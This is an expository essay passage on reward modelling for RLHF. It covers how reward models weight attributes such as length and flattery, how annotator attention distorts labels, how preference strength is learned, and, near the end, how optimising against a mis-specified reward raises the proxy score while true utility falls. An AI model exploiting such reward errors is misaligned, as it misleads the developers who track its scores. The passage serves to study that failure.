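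Both methods bring back the choice of functional form. Suppose a reward model has learned 2x − 0.2x² perfectly. A straight line fitted to its scores at levels 1, 3 and 5 has a slope of 0.8, which is the weight at level 3 only. Lengthening answers from level 1 to level 3 raises the score by 2.4, while shortening them from level 5 to level 3 lowers it by only 0.8. Reber and colleagues define separate effects for responses that have the attribute and responses that lack it, and find that the two can differ substantially. A diminishing weight is one reason to expect this. A report of an average effect of "being long" therefore needs to state the starting levels and the size of the edits.

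The double rewrite also assumes that the side effects of rewriting add to the score without interacting with the attribute. If correcting typos helps a formal answer more than a casual one, the method measures the value of formality in answers without typos, which may differ from its value in the original answers.

Developers who try to remove an attribute's influence also have to represent its effect. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a small non-linear model to predict the score from length and corrects the reward model with the fitted curve. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), some of the corrections grow roughly in proportion to length. *BiasReducer* (2026) estimates the direction and size of each correction separately, because detecting an attribute in the network's features doesn't reveal how the final layer uses it.

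### Do the weights match people's?

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewrites to compare reward models with people. They made responses longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. Each attribute had 100 pairs, with three human judgements per pair. On average across the five attributes, the difference in an attribute between the two responses correlated at 0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. The choices of reward models and language model judges, taken together, differed from the human majority's in 39.4 per cent of cases.

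That percentage overstates the error because it doesn't account for how close the choices were. Suppose people prefer the rewritten response with probability 0.6 in every pair, and a reward model predicts exactly 0.6. The model always gives the rewritten response the higher score, but a majority of three people prefers it in only 65 per cent of pairs, so a perfect model would disagree with the majority 35 per cent of the time. This noise can't explain the results for jargon and vagueness, where reward models disagreed with the majority in more than half of the cases. In many of those pairs, the models must have given the higher score to the response that most people would reject.

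In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models read two responses and name behaviours that might explain why a reward model scored one higher. They then added each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. For behaviours proposed by GPT-4o, the addition raised the score and the removal lowered it in 35 to 38 per cent of cases. Training smaller language models on the results of such edits raised this rate to between 38 and 48 per cent. If edits moved scores up or down at random, the rate would be 25 per cent.

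Most of these plausible explanations therefore failed, although some may have failed because of the rewriting. He and colleagues rewrote each response only once, so a rewriter that improves every text could hide the effect of removing a behaviour. Diminishing weights could also hide it. For example, removing a little detail from a response that already has plenty may hardly change its score.

### When the labels reflect more than preferences

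Even a researcher who reads the weights correctly learns only what the reward model inferred from its labels, which depend on how developers collected the data as well as on what people value. Besides the case in which no Bradley–Terry score fits the choices, Pukdee and colleagues identify one in which a score always fits. If the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from two distributions, the best score is

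ln(probability of the response among preferred ones / probability among rejected ones).

This can happen when developers create training pairs by having a strong language model write the preferred response and a weak one the rejected response. Suppose their answers differ only in length. Measured in hundreds of words, the lengths are normally distributed with a mean of 5 for the strong model and 3 for the weak one, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The score is then 2x plus a constant, where x is the length, so utility is linear with a weight of 2. If the weak model's lengths have a standard deviation of 2 instead, the score is a quadratic that peaks at about 570 words. A flexible network would learn either curve correctly, but neither would measure how long readers want answers to be.

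Pukdee and colleagues warn that a Bradley–Terry score may not fit if one response in a pair is an edited version of the other. Bharadwaj and colleagues create such pairs and train reward models on them to reduce the models' biases. In their tests, this reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent without harming performance on a general benchmark, so the method can be useful even without a theoretical guarantee.

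Errors in the assumed model of human choice can distort the reward in another way. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, assumes that annotators have limited attention and writes the log-odds of a choice as

η + β × (true difference in reward).

Here β measures how well the annotator can detect the difference in that pair, and η is a default, such as a habit of choosing the more familiar format. A near-even split can mean that two responses are about equally good, or that one contains a serious error that few annotators noticed.

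Xing proves that choices alone cannot separate reward, attention and defaults. If the defaults can take any value, every possible reward fits the data. If the defaults are zero, any reward that puts each pair in the right order still fits, given suitable attention levels. In the running example, the log-odds are 2.4 for 3 against 1, 0.8 for 5 against 3, and 3.2 for 5 against 1. A linear reward of 1.2x gives the same log-odds if attention is 1, 1/3 and 2/3. The annotators may therefore value every unit of x equally but find it hard to tell two long answers apart. A larger network would fit the quadratic perfectly but couldn't show whether the reward is curved or attention varies between pairs.

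Uneven attention can make a model rank responses in the wrong order even when most people choose the better response in every pair. Suppose the true order is A, B, C. People choose A over B and A over C with probability 0.60 each, but the flaw in C is obvious next to B, so they choose B over C with probability 0.88. If all three pairs are equally common, a Bradley–Terry model that fits a separate score for each response ranks them by their share of wins. B wins 64 per cent of its comparisons and A wins 60 per cent, so the model ranks B first.

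It is unclear how often this happens. Xing examined 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena for cyclic preferences. Cyclic patterns made up 4.2 per cent of the weighted variation in log-odds, while sampling noise alone would produce an average of 2.5 per cent. The excess is statistically significant (p = 0.008) but small, and pooling different prompts and voters could have caused it. A good fit is only partly reassuring, because the linear reward with uneven attention in the running example would produce no cycles.

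Developers need evidence beyond ordinary labels to separate attention from reward. They could give some annotators more time or a fact-checking tool and see whether near-even splits become clearly one-sided.

### How strong a preference is

The size of a strong preference is also hard to learn from choices. In a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of A over B equal the log-odds of A over C plus those of C over B. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, consider data in which A beats C with probability 0.99 and C beats B with probability 0.02. Two reward models learn the second probability exactly but are each off by 1 per cent on the first, one at 0.9999 and the other at 0.9801. The first then predicts that A beats B with probability 0.995, and the second predicts 0.50. (Xu and Kankanhalli print 0.96 for the first figure,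 but their formula gives 0.995.)

The predictions differ so much because probabilities of 0.9801 and 0.9999 correspond to utility differences of 3.9 and 9.2. A developer who observes only choices would have to repeat the comparison many times to distinguish the two probabilities. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the same sensitivity arises with any smooth choice curve that approaches 0 and 1, so replacing the logistic curve with a cumulative normal curve doesn't remove it.

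Large preference datasets typically show each comparison only once, as Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, point out. Their method adds information about the strength of each preference, such as how far annotators agreed or how quickly they answered. It sorts comparisons from strongest to weakest within a group, for instance all those by one annotator, and trains the reward model to reproduce that order. For two comparisons with utility differences s₁ and s₂, where the first preference is the stronger one, the model maximises

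[exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1)] × [exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1)].

With a single comparison, the method reduces to the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

A ranking of preferences by strength can reveal curvature even when each comparison appears only once. In the running example, the preference for 3 over 1 is stronger than the preference for 5 over 3. The quadratic utility can give this order a probability above one half, but a linear utility cannot, because it makes s₁ and s₂ equal.

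Kaufmann and colleagues tested several measures of preference strength on human judgements of chatbot answers. Using agreement among four annotators raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over the Bradley–Terry baseline. The method also matched the baseline's accuracy on that test with about 30 per cent fewer pairs. Asking annotators whether their preference was slight or clear raised accuracy by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant, and response times did not help.

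The failure of response times is surprising given a perceptual experiment that Xing reanalysed, in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Their times indicated the size of the difference far better than a single choice did. But judging an angle is much simpler than comparing two long texts. Kaufmann and colleagues also note that their annotators filled in other ratings during the recorded time, so timing the choice alone might work better.

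None of these measures reflects utility alone. Annotators may disagree because their tastes differ, and may answer quickly because a difference is easy to see, even if it is unimportant. An attribute that readers can check at a glance, such as length, could then receive too much weight compared with accuracy.

### Optimising beyond the data

A reward model that makes small errors on typical answers can still cause large errors when a developer uses it to train a language model. This is because training favours the answers that score highest, including those that score highly by mistake. In the running example, people compared only levels 1, 3 and 5. Suppose the language model can also write answers at level 8. The table shows the change in utility that each fitted form predicts from level 5 to level 8.

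| Form fitted to levels 1, 3 and 5 | Predicted change from 5 to 8 |
|---|---|
| Linear | +2.2 |
| Network with a bend at 3 | +1.2 |
| Logarithm | +0.9 |
| Box–Cox | +0.6 |
| Quadratic (true) | −1.8 |

The network and the Box–Cox form fit every comparison perfectly but get the sign wrong. The network extends its last straight segment because no comparison required another bend. A more flexible network could bend again above level 5, but the data would not determine where or in which direction.

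To see what happens as optimisation gets stronger, suppose a language model writes answers at levels 1 to 8 equally often. For each prompt, the developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest linear score.

| Answers generated per prompt | Average level chosen | Average linear score | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 3.90 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 4.16 |
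| 4 | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.98 |
| 16 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 3.32 |

The linear score rises in every row, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress. True utility improves at first, because the selection removes very short answers, and then falls below its starting point.

If the language model wrote only answers at levels 1 to 5, the linear reward would correctly pick level 5. Even within that range, a wrong slope can lead to the wrong choice if increasing x also has a drawback. Suppose each unit of x also reduces utility by 0.5, for example because longer answers take longer to read. The best level is then 3.75, but the linear weight of 0.74 exceeds 0.5 at every level, so the developer would still choose level 5.

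Reinforcement learning can go further than choosing among samples, because it makes high-scoring answers more common in the next round. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. The penalty keeps answers closer to those that people compared, but also prevents some real improvements.

Pukdee and colleagues measured how a mismatch between training and test data affects reward models. They trained a linear final layer on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, then tested all four versions on answers from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback. The correct labels for the test came from another reward model. They also calculated each dataset's connectivity, which is low if two possible reward functions can nearly agree on the training comparisons but differ widely on the test answers.

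| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with the lowest connectivity, both focused on safety, produced the least accurate models. With only four datasets, this pattern is suggestive at best. SHP had the highest connectivity but came second in accuracy, probably because its typical score differences were smaller. The experiment also involved no optimisation, which would move answers further from the training data than changing the dataset does.

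Xing cites earlier work in which reward models became less reliable under optimisation pressure. Kaufmann and colleagues trained policies on their learned rewards in three simulated robot tasks and a motorway-merging task. The policies generally did better when the reward model had learned the strength of preferences, but with only five runs per setting, the differences often fell within the confidence intervals.

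A few new comparisons where the reward model predicts choices badly can improve it more than a larger network would. In the running example, people would choose level 8 over level 5 only 14 per cent of the time, while the linear reward predicts 90 per cent. Ten such comparisons would usually be enough to expose the error. Developers can't collect them until the language model produces answers at level 8, so they need to keep collecting comparisons of its latest answers during training.
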